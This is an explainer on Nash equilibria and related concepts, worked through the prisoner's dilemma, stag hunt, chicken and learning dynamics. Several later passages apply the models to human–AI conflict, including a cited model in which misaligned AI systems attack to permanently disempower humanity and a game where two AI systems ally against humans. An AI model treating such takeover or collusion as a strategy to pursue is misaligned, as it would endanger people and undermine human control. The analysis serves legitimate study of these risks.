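# Strong and weak Nash equilibria, and long-run outcomes between humans and AI systems

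## Games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who developed it as a graduate student at Princeton between 1948 and 1950. Economists use it to study prices, auctions and bargaining. Political scientists use it to study deterrence and arms control, and biologists use it to study the behaviour of animals and plants. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to ask whether people and advanced AI systems would fight, trade or leave one another alone.

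Nash defined his equilibrium for what he called non-cooperative games. John Harsanyi explains in Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, that players in these games can't make enforceable agreements or irrevocable threats, as they can in cooperative games. Two hostile states with no authority above them are in a non-cooperative game, while a buyer and a seller with a contract that a court can enforce are in a cooperative one.

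### Players, strategies and payoffs

The simplest kind of game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions (Osborne 2004, *Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter). Payoffs are numbers that stand for those preferences. If a player prefers outcome a to b and b to c, an analyst can assign payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −2. Only the order matters unless players randomise or meet repeatedly, in which case the sizes matter too.

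Every player chooses an action once, without knowing what the others have chosen. An action can be a complicated plan, which is why people also call actions "strategies". Osborne's example is an instruction to buy 100 shares if the price falls below $10 and otherwise to buy nothing.

A payoff matrix fully describes a two-player game. Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's. The most famous such game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects are held separately, and a prosecutor offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and testifying counts as defecting. The payoffs are T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating against a defector. In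 the prisoner's dilemma T > R > P > S, here with the values 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5★ |
| Row defects | 5★, 0 | 1★, 1★ |

The stars mark best responses. A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any of its other strategies, given what the others do. We find Row's best responses by comparing its payoffs down each column. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so the 5 gets a star. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the 1 gets a star. We find Column's best responses in the same way, by comparing its payoffs across each row. A cell in which both numbers have a star is a Nash equilibrium, because each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one Nash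 equilibrium, mutual defection.

In symbols, a set of strategies e is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(e) ≥ uᵢ(x, e₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy x open to player i.

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, and e₋ᵢ means that everybody except i keeps to e. The condition means that no player can do better by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection meets it, since 1 ≥ 0 for both players. Mutual cooperation fails it, since 3 is less than 5. Because the condition uses ≥ rather than >, a player may be indifferent between its equilibrium strategy and another one, and this possibility distinguishes weak equilibria from strict ones.

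Defection is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning that it is best for a player whatever the others do. Cooperation is strictly dominated because defection gives a higher payoff in both columns. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so it can't appear in a Nash equilibrium, and in larger games analysts eliminate such strategies before looking for equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that, because defection is dominant, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to choose it, not what the other player wants or whether the other is rational.

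The inequality covers only changes of strategy by one player at a time, not by both together. A game's only equilibrium can therefore give each player a payoff of 1 even when another outcome would give each of them 3.

### The stag hunt and chicken

In most games the best thing to do depends on what the other player does. The stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, is about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The order of payoffs is R > T ≥ P > S, or the same with P above T; what matters is that R is on top and S at the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version with R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 0:

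| Stag hunt | Column cooperates (stag) | Column defects (hare) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates (stag) | 4★, 4★ | 0, 3 |
| Row defects (hare) | 3, 0 | 3★, 3★ |

Two cells now have a pair of stars, so the game has two Nash equilibria: both hunters go for the stag, or both go for a hare. If the other hunter goes for the stag, a hunter gets 4 by joining in and 3 by going for a hare. If the other goes for a hare, a hunter who goes for the stag gets nothing. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but both going for a hare is still an equilibrium because neither hunter gains by switching alone.

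It can be hard to tell from outside whether a real conflict is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Osborne models an arms race both ways. If each country would most like to be the only one with nuclear bombs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both build. If bombs cost so much that each country would rather have none on either side than be the only one armed, the race is a stag hunt, and mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. The two models differ only in whether T, the payoff to arming alone, is higher than R, the payoff to mutual restraint. Much of the disagreement about how to apply these games is about that comparison. Osborne says he isn't claiming that arms races, duopolies or joint projects are prisoner's dilemmas, only that they are if the preferences fit.

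Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other. Each wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. Biologists know a close relative as Hawk–Dove, in which two animals contest some prey. Osborne's description of that contest fixes the order of payoffs. Each animal prefers aggression against a passive opponent (T > R) and passivity against an aggressive one (S > P), and whatever it does itself, it prefers the opponent to be passive (R > S and T > P). Together these give T > R > S > P. The numbers from the prisoner's dilemma will do again, with the bottom two exchanged, so that S = 1 and P = 0:

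| Chicken | Column cooperates (swerves) | Column defects (goes straight) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates (swerves) | 3, 3 | 1★, 5★ |
| Row defects (goes straight) | 5★, 1★ | 0, 0 |

The table again has two equilibria, but in each of them one side gives way. Row prefers the lower-left cell and Column prefers the upper-right one. If each holds out for the equilibrium it prefers, they collide, which is the worst outcome for both.

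### Mixed strategies and Nash's theorem

Some games have no cell with two stars. In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, Column pays Row a dollar, and if they differ, Row pays Column.

| Matching pennies | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row shows heads | 1★, −1 | −1, 1★ |
| Row shows tails | −1, 1★ | 1★, −1 |

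In every cell the loser would have done better by showing the other side, so no cell is a Nash equilibrium. The game does have an equilibrium if players can randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's ordinary ("pure") strategies, and its payoff is the average of their payoffs, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose that Column shows heads with probability q. Row then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above one half, Row should always show heads, and Column should respond by always showing tails, so that can't be an equilibrium. A q below one half fails in the mirror-image way. Only at q = ½ is Row willing to randomise at all, and the same argument applies to Column. In the equilibrium each therefore shows heads half the time and expects to win nothing on average. The calculation uses a general condition from Nash (1951),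 in *Non-Cooperative Games*: a mixed strategy in equilibrium gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are themselves best responses. (One consequence is that a player who is mixing could switch to any of them at no cost, so a mixed equilibrium is never strict.)

Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in addition to the two in the table. If the other driver swerves with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p for swerving and 5p for going straight. These are equal at p = ⅓, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight with probability ⅔. They crash with probability 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 5/3, less than the 3 each would get if both swerved.

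*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) gave the first proof that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, if mixed strategies are allowed. A game is finite if it has finitely many players and each has finitely many pure strategies. Nash's 1951 paper improved the proof and showed that when players are in identical positions, there is always an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. In chicken, this is the mixed equilibrium, the only one in which the players sometimes crash. The theorem does not guarantee that a game has only one equilibrium, or that an equilibrium is good for any of the players.

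### Why an equilibrium might predict behaviour

A game can have an equilibrium that its players never reach. Nash discussed how players might reach one in a few pages of his doctoral thesis. According to Harold Kuhn, Nash never published those pages elsewhere.

One way players could reach an equilibrium is by reasoning: they meet once, know the whole structure of the game and work out what rational players would do. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". The players must be rational and know one another's payoffs, and even that is often not enough. Osborne notes that in many games, what players can deduce from one another's rationality differs from Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a rational hunter can justify either choice, depending on what they expect the other hunter to do. In such games, reasoning leads players to an equilibrium only if something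 else aligns their expectations. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem, because defecting is better for each player whatever the other does.

An agreement could align the players' expectations. Suppose they can talk beforehand but nobody will enforce what they say. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player then has a reason to break a promise to cooperate, whereas two hunters who have agreed to hunt the stag have no reason to leave if each expects the other to stay. Only agreements on a Nash equilibrium are self-enforcing in this way. This explanation requires communication and trust that the other side will keep its word, and talking doesn't always create that trust. In one of Osborne's versions of the security dilemma, a country's payoff is 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for arming alone, 1 for mutual arming and 0 for restraint against an armed rival. A country that secretly plans to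 arm gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival doesn't, so it would promise restraint whatever its plans.

The least demanding route to equilibrium is gradual adaptation, which Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation. Each position in the game has a large population of participants, and chance picks who plays whom. The participants needn't be rational or understand the game. They only have to notice which strategies have done well and move towards them. Nash argued that if the frequencies of the strategies settle down, the only ones still in use are best responses to what everybody else is doing, so the result is an equilibrium. This requires a great deal of repetition against changing opponents, in a game that stays the same.

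How people adapt also matters. The economist Jörgen Weibull, in his part of the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, compared two kinds of adaptation. If some people will try a better-than-average strategy even when nobody is using it, every state in which the population comes to rest is a Nash equilibrium, but if people only copy strategies already in use, the population can also come to rest elsewhere. For example, a population of pure imitators who all cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma will go on cooperating forever, since there is no defector to copy. That state isn't stable, because if a few defectors appear, they earn 5 where the others earn 3, and imitation spreads defection. Weibull showed that under a broad class of imitation rules, every state that survives such disturbances is a Nash equilibrium. Simulations also suggest that the learning rule matters. In *Melioration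 Learning in Two-Person Games*, pairs of artificial agents that shifted towards whichever choice had given better payoffs so far ended up at a pure equilibrium in games without a dominant choice. In one of those games, agents with a different learning rule more often finished outside equilibrium.

Experiments with people playing single prisoner's dilemmas have given mixed results. In one that Osborne reports, 78% of subjects defected in the last 10 of 20 rounds against different opponents. In two others, with very low stakes, between 50% and 94% defected, and between 29% and 70% did when subjects could talk face to face. In 2004, Osborne called the evidence inconclusive, because the cooperators may have cared about the other person's money or may not have had enough practice. Mistaken beliefs about the opponent can't explain their cooperation, since defection pays more under any belief. Talking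 also shouldn't make a difference if the payoffs were those in the matrix. Most likely, many subjects were playing a game with different payoffs from the ones the experimenters wrote down.

### Three meanings of "long-run outcome"

A prediction that two parties will cooperate or fight "in the long run" can mean any of three things, and an argument for one usually doesn't support the others.

"Long-run outcome" can mean the point where a process of adaptation settles. The payoff matrix stays fixed, opponents keep changing, and no player expects today's choice to affect how others treat them tomorrow. Under those conditions, players in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting, provided they experiment a little.

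"Long-run outcome" can also mean an equilibrium of a repeated game, in which the same players know they will meet again. A strategy is then a plan for the whole series, and a player's choice in one round can depend on earlier rounds. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues didn't defect in every round. Nash sent Flood and Dresher a short comment, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that distinguished a series of known length from one with no fixed end. For the open-ended kind, he described a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting for ever. Two players who both follow it can be in equilibrium while cooperating in every round, because a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 in that round but 1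 instead of 3 in each later round. Whether this loss deters defection depends on how much the players care about later rounds.

"Long-run outcome" can also mean the outcome after the players' powers have changed, which the other two senses don't cover because they keep the payoffs fixed. Suppose Row grows stronger in the stag hunt above, so that taking advantage of a cooperative partner pays it 5 instead of 3. Growth in an AI system's abilities could have this effect. Row now does better by defecting whatever Column does. Column's payoffs haven't changed, and it would still cooperate with a cooperator, but it defects because it can see that Row will. The encyclopedia calls such a game a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, because the argument works only if Column knows Row's payoffs and knows that Row is rational. The cooperative equilibrium, worth 4 to each, no longer exists, and both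 sides get 3, so Row is worse off for having become stronger.

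## Strict and weak equilibria, and why mutual defection is strict

A player in a Nash equilibrium can't gain by switching alone, but switching may or may not cost it something. If every player would lose by switching alone, the equilibrium is strict. In symbols, e is a strict equilibrium if

uᵢ(e) > uᵢ(x, e₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy x other than the one i uses in e.

This is Nash's condition with > in place of ≥. A Nash equilibrium that isn't strict is weak. In a weak equilibrium at least one player i has another strategy x for which

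uᵢ(x, e₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(e),

so that player could switch and do equally well.

The two-starred cells in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken are all strict equilibria. Osborne gives a small game in which the only two-starred cell is a weak one:

| A weak equilibrium | Column plays left | Column plays middle | Column plays right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays top | 1★, 1★ | 1★, 0 | 0, 1★ |
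| Row plays bottom | 1★, 0 | 0, 1★ | 1★, 0 |

In the upper-left cell, both players get 1. Row would still get 1 by switching to bottom, and Column would still get 1 by switching to right, so neither has a reason to leave or to stay. If Row switches to bottom, Column does better by playing middle, and play moves away from the equilibrium. A cell with two stars is a weak equilibrium if Row has another star in the same column or Column has another star in the same row.

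### Two uses of "strong"

Popular accounts often call mutual defection the only "strong" equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. The 2014 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry did so, and explained that each player could only do worse by changing its move alone, which is the definition of strict. The 2025 revision changes the word to "strict" in that sentence but keeps "strong" in a later section. Game theorists have also used "strong" to mean strict. Harsanyi did so in his 1973 paper *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, which calls an equilibrium strong if each player's strategy is its only best reply, and weak otherwise. He noted in a footnote that Robert Aumann had used "strong" in a different sense in 1959.

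An equilibrium is strong in Aumann's sense if no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. *Alternative Concepts*, a chapter of lecture notes by the computer scientist Krzysztof Apt, defines both strict and strong equilibria and describes mutual defection as "strict but not strong". A player who switches to cooperation alone falls from a payoff of 1 to 0, but if both players switch, each rises from 1 to 3. Someone who knows only Aumann's definition will take "mutual defection is a strong equilibrium" to mean that the two players can't do better together, which is false.

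An equilibrium can also be strong without being strict. If every player in a game gets a payoff of 1 whatever anyone does, every outcome is a strong equilibrium because no group can gain by changing strategies, and a weak one because no player would lose by changing. From here on, "strict" and "weak" have the meanings defined above, and "strong" refers only to Aumann's concept.

### The proof for mutual defection

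The proof needs two inequalities, T > R and P > S, and goes through the cells of the matrix:

- If both players cooperate, either of them gains T − R by defecting, so this is not an equilibrium.
- If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains P − S by defecting too, so neither one-sided outcome is an equilibrium.
- If both defect, a player who switches alone goes from P to S and loses P − S. That loss is positive for both players, so mutual defection is a strict equilibrium.

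Allowing the players to randomise doesn't add any equilibria. If the other player cooperates with probability q, the gain from defecting rather than cooperating is

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

This is positive for every q from 0 to 1. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it equals 1 + q. A best response therefore never includes any chance of cooperating, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game.

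P − S is the amount a player loses by being the only one to stop. Suppose two armies are fighting. Each gets P if the fighting goes on and S if it lays down its arms while the other doesn't. The loss from stopping alone doesn't depend on T − R, the temptation to attack a peaceful opponent. In Osborne's security dilemma, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, but P is still 1 and S is still 0, so once both countries have armed, a country that disarms alone loses as much as it would in the prisoner's dilemma.

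The proof also depends on which alternatives to defection the model includes. The encyclopedia describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma with a third move, staying out. If either player stays out, both get a payoff between P and R, say 2. A player can then gain 1 by switching from mutual defection to staying out, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Both staying out is an equilibrium, but a weak one, because once one player stays out, the other's move doesn't change the payoffs. Calling a conflict a strict equilibrium therefore assumes that neither side can do better by withdrawing.

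### When P equals S

If P falls from 1 to 0 and the other payoffs stay the same, mutual defection becomes as bad as cooperating against a defector.

| P equals S | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0★, 5★ |
| Row defects | 5★, 0★ | 0★, 0★ |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but it is now weak, because a player who switches to cooperation alone still gets 0. The two outcomes where only one player defects are now weak equilibria as well. In the upper-right cell, Row gets 0 and would also get 0 by defecting, while Column would fall from 5 to 3 by cooperating. Mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium, because T is greater than R.

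(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that mutual defection remains the only Nash equilibrium when P equals S, but the table has two more. The entry's wording also covers a tie between T and R, and there it goes wrong in another way. With T = R and P > S, mutual defection stays strict and mutual cooperation becomes a weak equilibrium.)

A tie like this can describe a side that fares equally badly whether or not it fights back. Usually only one side is in that position. Suppose Row gets 0 whether it resists an attack or submits, while Column keeps its original payoffs of 1 from a fight and 5 from Row's submission. The game then has two equilibria without randomising. Column attacks in both, while Row resists in one and submits in the other. (Column won't submit, because it would still get 1 less than by fighting.) Row gets 0 in both equilibria, but Column gets 4 more when Row submits.

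The theory doesn't predict whether Row will fight. That depends on something the matrix leaves out, such as anger, principle or a belief that the attacker might lose its nerve. Row's best response to an attack becomes surrender if Column can credibly promise to treat it slightly better after a surrender than after a defeat, and fighting if Row expects slightly worse treatment after a surrender. When both sides face the same tie, raising S a little above P turns the game into chicken, and raising P a little above S restores the prisoner's dilemma.

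None of this makes mutual peace (the upper-left cell) more likely. Row can stop fighting without lowering its payoff, but Column still prefers a payoff of 5 to one of 3 and keeps attacking. A weak equilibrium of mutual defection can therefore end in one side's submission as easily as it can persist.

Row does have one reason to resist, which is that defecting never gives it a lower payoff than cooperating and gives it a higher one if Column holds back. If Row puts the chance of that at 1%, defecting raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. That breaks an exact tie, but submission is better if fighting back lowers Row's payoff by more than about 0.02.

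Exact ties can arise in real conflicts because the payoffs aren't picked at random. For example, a side that expects a defecting opponent to destroy it whether or not it cooperates has P equal to S. Ties are also routine in repeated games, since two plans may differ only in situations that never arise. This is consistent with Harsanyi's proof that games with an even or infinite number of equilibria are exceptional, because that result means payoffs picked at random from a continuous range would produce such a game with probability zero. The game in the table is one of these exceptions. Whenever one player is certain to defect, the other can cooperate with any probability, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

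### Why mixed equilibria are weak

A player who randomises in equilibrium could switch to any strategy in its mixture without lowering its payoff, so every strict equilibrium consists of pure strategies. Apt points out that matching pennies therefore has no strict equilibrium, and that Nash's theorem has no counterpart for strict equilibria.

### Small changes and rare mistakes

Payoffs in a model are estimates, and a strict equilibrium in a finite game survives small errors in them. Let d be the smallest loss any player would suffer by switching strategies alone. Each inequality in the definition of a strict equilibrium compares two payoffs, so all the inequalities still hold if every payoff changes by less than d/2. For mutual defection with the usual payoffs, d is 1, so the equilibrium survives if every payoff changes by less than 1/2. For a weak equilibrium, d is 0, and an arbitrarily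 small change in the payoffs can destroy it.

In practice, people may not respond to an arbitrarily small change in payoffs. Game theorists call a set of strategies an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. Suppose P and S are both 0, and S rises to 0.01. Mutual defection is no longer a Nash equilibrium, but it is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01, and players who overlook gains of that size may keep defecting.

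An equilibrium can survive small errors without being the only reasonable prediction. Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2019), in *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium*, studied a more demanding condition, which requires that when each player knows only that its payoffs are very probably the ones in the model, every equilibrium of the resulting game is close to the original equilibrium. They proved, under some continuity requirements on payoffs, that an equilibrium meets this condition if and only if it is the original game's only correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, an outsider picks a combination of strategies at random and privately recommends to each player its part, and no player gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

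Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma passes because no player would follow a recommendation to cooperate. Both equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, but neither passes, because the other is also an equilibrium. Strictness is therefore enough to show that a conflict can last, but not that the players will end up in one.

Strict equilibria also survive rare mistakes. If the other player occasionally departs from the equilibrium, a strict best response stays best as long as the probability of departure is low enough, and how low depends on the payoffs. In the stag equilibrium of the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 3 and 0, hunting the stag remains best as long as the other player hunts hares less than a quarter of the time. In the hare equilibrium, hunting hares remains best unless the other player hunts the stag more than three quarters of the time. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma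 survives mistakes at any rate, because defecting is dominant. Even when P equals S, rare mistakes make mutual defection more stable than the one-sided equilibria, because the cooperating player gains slightly by defecting if the other sometimes cooperates by mistake. Mutual defection is then only a weak equilibrium, so a weak equilibrium can withstand mistakes and still be fragile when the payoffs change.

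### Evolution and learning

Biologists ask a related question about populations. Suppose that everybody in a large population uses the same strategy and a few mutants appear with a different one. The common strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns more than any mutant strategy as long as the mutants are rare enough. Let e be the common strategy, x the mutant one and ε the mutants' share, and write u(e, x) for the payoff to e against x. With random pairing, e does better if

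(1 − ε)u(e, e) + εu(e, x) > (1 − ε)u(x, e) + εu(x, x).

If (e, e) is a strict equilibrium, u(e, e) is greater than u(x, e). When ε is small, these two terms outweigh the others, so the inequality holds. A symmetric strict equilibrium is therefore always evolutionarily stable.

In a population of defectors with a share ε of cooperators, defectors earn 1 + 4ε on average and cooperators earn 3ε. If one individual in a hundred cooperates, defectors earn 1.01 more than cooperators. When P falls to 0, defectors earn 5ε and cooperators still earn 3ε, so the difference shrinks to 0.02. Defection remains evolutionarily stable even though it is no longer a strict equilibrium, but selection against cooperators is about fifty times weaker.

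This result holds only if pairing is random. Suppose a rare cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r, perhaps because they live close together. It then earns 3r on average, while defectors, who nearly always meet one another, earn about 1. Cooperation spreads if r is greater than one third. Strictness protects mutual defection against individuals who switch to cooperation alone, but not against cooperators who meet one another often enough.

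A similar result holds for players who learn. In a widely studied family of learning rules, "follow the regularized leader", each player keeps a running score of how well each of its strategies would have done, and favours those with high scores without immediately dropping the others. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, proved that when all players learn this way from noisy or partial information, play that starts close to a Nash equilibrium stays close and converges to it, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, if and only if the equilibrium is strict.

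The game with P equal to S shows how a weak equilibrium fails. Suppose two players adjust by the replicator dynamics, the simplest member of this family, without noise. Row starts by cooperating 10% of the time and Column 4%. Each shifts towards defection only because the other sometimes cooperates. Column's cooperation dies out first, and Row then has no incentive to change, so Row keeps cooperating about 6% of the time. Play therefore never reaches mutual defection, even though it started nearby. If P were 1 again, both players would end up always defecting.

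Noise further weakens the case for mixed equilibria. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) added continual random shocks to the players' scores. They found that in any game and at any level of noise, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. If play converges, it converges to a pure Nash equilibrium, and a single state is stable and attracting only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. In games like matching pennies, the players drift away from the mixed equilibrium and wander between their pure strategies.

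These theorems apply to particular learning rules. Cauvin and colleagues stress that strict and stable equilibria are not equivalent in some other models of noisy learning. An earlier paper, *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014), cites results by Imhof and by Hofbauer and Imhof that, in evolving populations whose payoffs are subject to random shocks, strict equilibria are stable if the shocks don't vary too much from one strategy to another. All of these results describe play near an equilibrium, so they don't show which equilibrium the players reach in a game with two strict ones.

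### Stability is not desirability

Mutual defection is strict regardless of how R compares with P. Raising R from 3 to 4.9 makes mutual cooperation much more attractive to both players, but a player who stops defecting while the other continues still loses 1.

A war that ruins both sides can be as stable as a minor trade dispute, because the strictness of mutual defection depends on the difference between P and S, not on how low they are. If P is −99 and S is −100, with T and R still 5 and 3, mutual defection is a catastrophe for both players. It is still as strict as before, because a player who stops defecting alone still loses 1 point.

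Bad equilibria needn't involve hostility. Osborne mentions the view that Beta was a better video recording format than VHS, though most people adopted VHS. If that view is right, everybody would have been better off if they had all used Beta, but a household that switched alone would have had a machine that didn't match anyone else's.

Mutual defection can be a strict equilibrium even when both players prefer it to mutual cooperation. If the payoffs are T = 5, P = 3, R = 1 and S = 0, then T is still greater than R and P is still greater than S, so the same proof applies. But each player gets 3 when both defect and would get only 1 if both cooperated, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

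## Pareto-optimal cooperation and equilibria that groups cannot improve on

Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Economists describe this problem using concepts that go back to Vilfredo Pareto. A change from one outcome to another is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one player better off and no player worse off. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change from it would be a Pareto improvement.

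In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the only outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. Moving away from any other outcome makes at least one player worse off. If both cooperate, one player can get more than 3 only if the other gets 0. If one player defects alone, it gets 5, and any other outcome would lower its payoff.

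Pareto optimality doesn't make an outcome stable or fair. In a prisoner's dilemma, every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto-optimal, but in each of them at least one player gains by switching strategy. An outcome can also be Pareto-optimal however unevenly the payoffs are divided. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma to model conflict between humans and misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals that humans don't want. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower or destroy the other permanently. A side that attacks a passive opponent gets 5,000, and the opponent gets 0. In that model, it is Pareto-optimal for AI systems to disempower humanity permanently, and also for humans to shut down every misaligned system.

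Salib and Goldstein call peace the best outcome "from a global perspective" because its payoffs have the largest total. Unlike Pareto optimality, this standard requires a common scale for adding up what humans and AI systems get.

The players could also toss a coin to decide who exploits whom. With the usual payoffs, each would then expect (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation. If T were 7 instead of 5, each would expect 3.5, and mutual cooperation would not be Pareto-optimal if coin tosses count as outcomes. With coin tosses included, mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal as long as 2R is at least T + S.

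### Strong equilibrium

Aumann (1959), in *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*, defined a strong equilibrium as a set of strategies e for which no group K of players has new strategies y such that

uᵢ(y, e₋K) > uᵢ(e) for every player i in K.

Here e₋K means that everyone outside the group K keeps to e. If K is a single player, this is Nash's condition, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If K is everyone, the condition requires that no other outcome is better than e for every player. This is slightly weaker than Pareto optimality, because it still allows for another outcome that is better for some players and equally good for the rest.

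Since mutual defection isn't strong and there is no other Nash equilibrium, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium at all.

One side can also surrender in a strong equilibrium. In the lopsided conflict, Row gets 0 whether it resists an attack or submits, while Column gets 1 from a fight and 5 from Row's submission. Submission is a strong equilibrium because Row can't gain by resisting and no joint change could give Column more than 5. Fighting isn't a strong equilibrium, because both sides would gain by moving to peace together, though peace isn't itself an equilibrium.

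Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, explained that he wanted the concept for games repeated without end, in which a player's payoff is its average over all rounds. He thought that a "steady state" of such a game would have to be an outcome he called acceptable: whichever group wants to do better, the remaining players can stop at least one of its members from doing so. His theorem is that the acceptable payoffs of a game are exactly the payoffs of strong equilibria in its endless repetition. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is acceptable, because a player who defects can be held to 1 by the other's defection and no plan gives both players more than 3. Mutual defection isn't, because nobody can stop the pair from getting 3 each. So a conflict with no strong equilibrium when the players meet once has a cooperative one when they meet for ever. (Not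 every game has an acceptable outcome, as Aumann also showed.)

### Coalition-proof equilibrium

Aumann's definition lets a group leave an equilibrium even for an outcome its own members would immediately abandon. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) replaced it with a condition for players who can talk freely but can't make binding commitments. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can make a self-enforcing change of strategies that benefits all its members. A change is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the original group could gain from a further self-enforcing change. Any change by a single player counts as self-enforcing.

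Mutual defection is coalition-proof. The two players could agree to cooperate and get 3 each, but either would then gain 2 by defecting, so the agreement isn't self-enforcing and doesn't disqualify the equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, make this argument and prove more generally that if repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated strategies leaves only one outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof.

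In a two-player game, an equilibrium is coalition-proof unless another Nash equilibrium gives both players more. That separates the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt:

| Equilibrium | Payoffs | Strict | Strong | Coalition-proof | Pareto-optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma, both defect | 1, 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Stag hunt, both hunt hares | 3, 3 | yes | no | no | no |
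| Stag hunt, both hunt the stag | 4, 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chicken, only Column goes straight | 1, 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The outcome in which both hunters hunt hares is not coalition-proof, because an agreement to hunt the stag would make both better off and would be self-enforcing. Coalition-proofness shows which agreements would hold once the players believed in them, but not whether the hunters would trust each other enough to make this one.

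### Humans and two AI systems

With three players, a pair can gain at the expense of the player it leaves out. Suppose that humans and two AI systems each choose Hold, which means staying out of any alliance, or Join, which means being ready to form one. The payoffs depend on how many join:

| Number who join | Each joiner gets | Each holder gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 2 |
| One | 1 | 2 |
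| Two | 3 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | – |

All-Hold is a strict equilibrium, since anyone who joins alone drops from 2 to 1. But it is not a strong equilibrium, because any two players who join together rise from 2 to 3, while the third drops to 0. The pair could be the two AI systems, or humans and one of them. As long as the third player holds, a member who leaves the alliance and goes back to Hold gets 2 instead of 3. The alliance is therefore self-enforcing, so All-Hold is not coalition-proof either.

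The alliance isn't an equilibrium either. The player left out gets 0 by holding, but if it joins, every player gets 1. All-Join is another strict equilibrium, because a player who leaves on its own gets 0. It isn't a strong equilibrium, because two players who leave together get 2 each.

The game has no strong equilibrium even if players can randomise. A player does better by joining than by holding exactly when the chance that both others hold is below one half. In the only equilibrium with randomisation, each player holds with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, and gets about 1.83 on average. Two players could raise this to about 2.41 each by both joining for certain.

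The game does have a coalition-proof equilibrium in Bernheim and colleagues' sense, but it is All-Join, where everyone gets half of what they would get in All-Hold. If one player is sure to join, the other two face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both hold and 1 if both join, but if only one joins, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agreement between these two to hold would therefore collapse. An agreement by all three to hold would collapse too, because any two players could gain by joining together.

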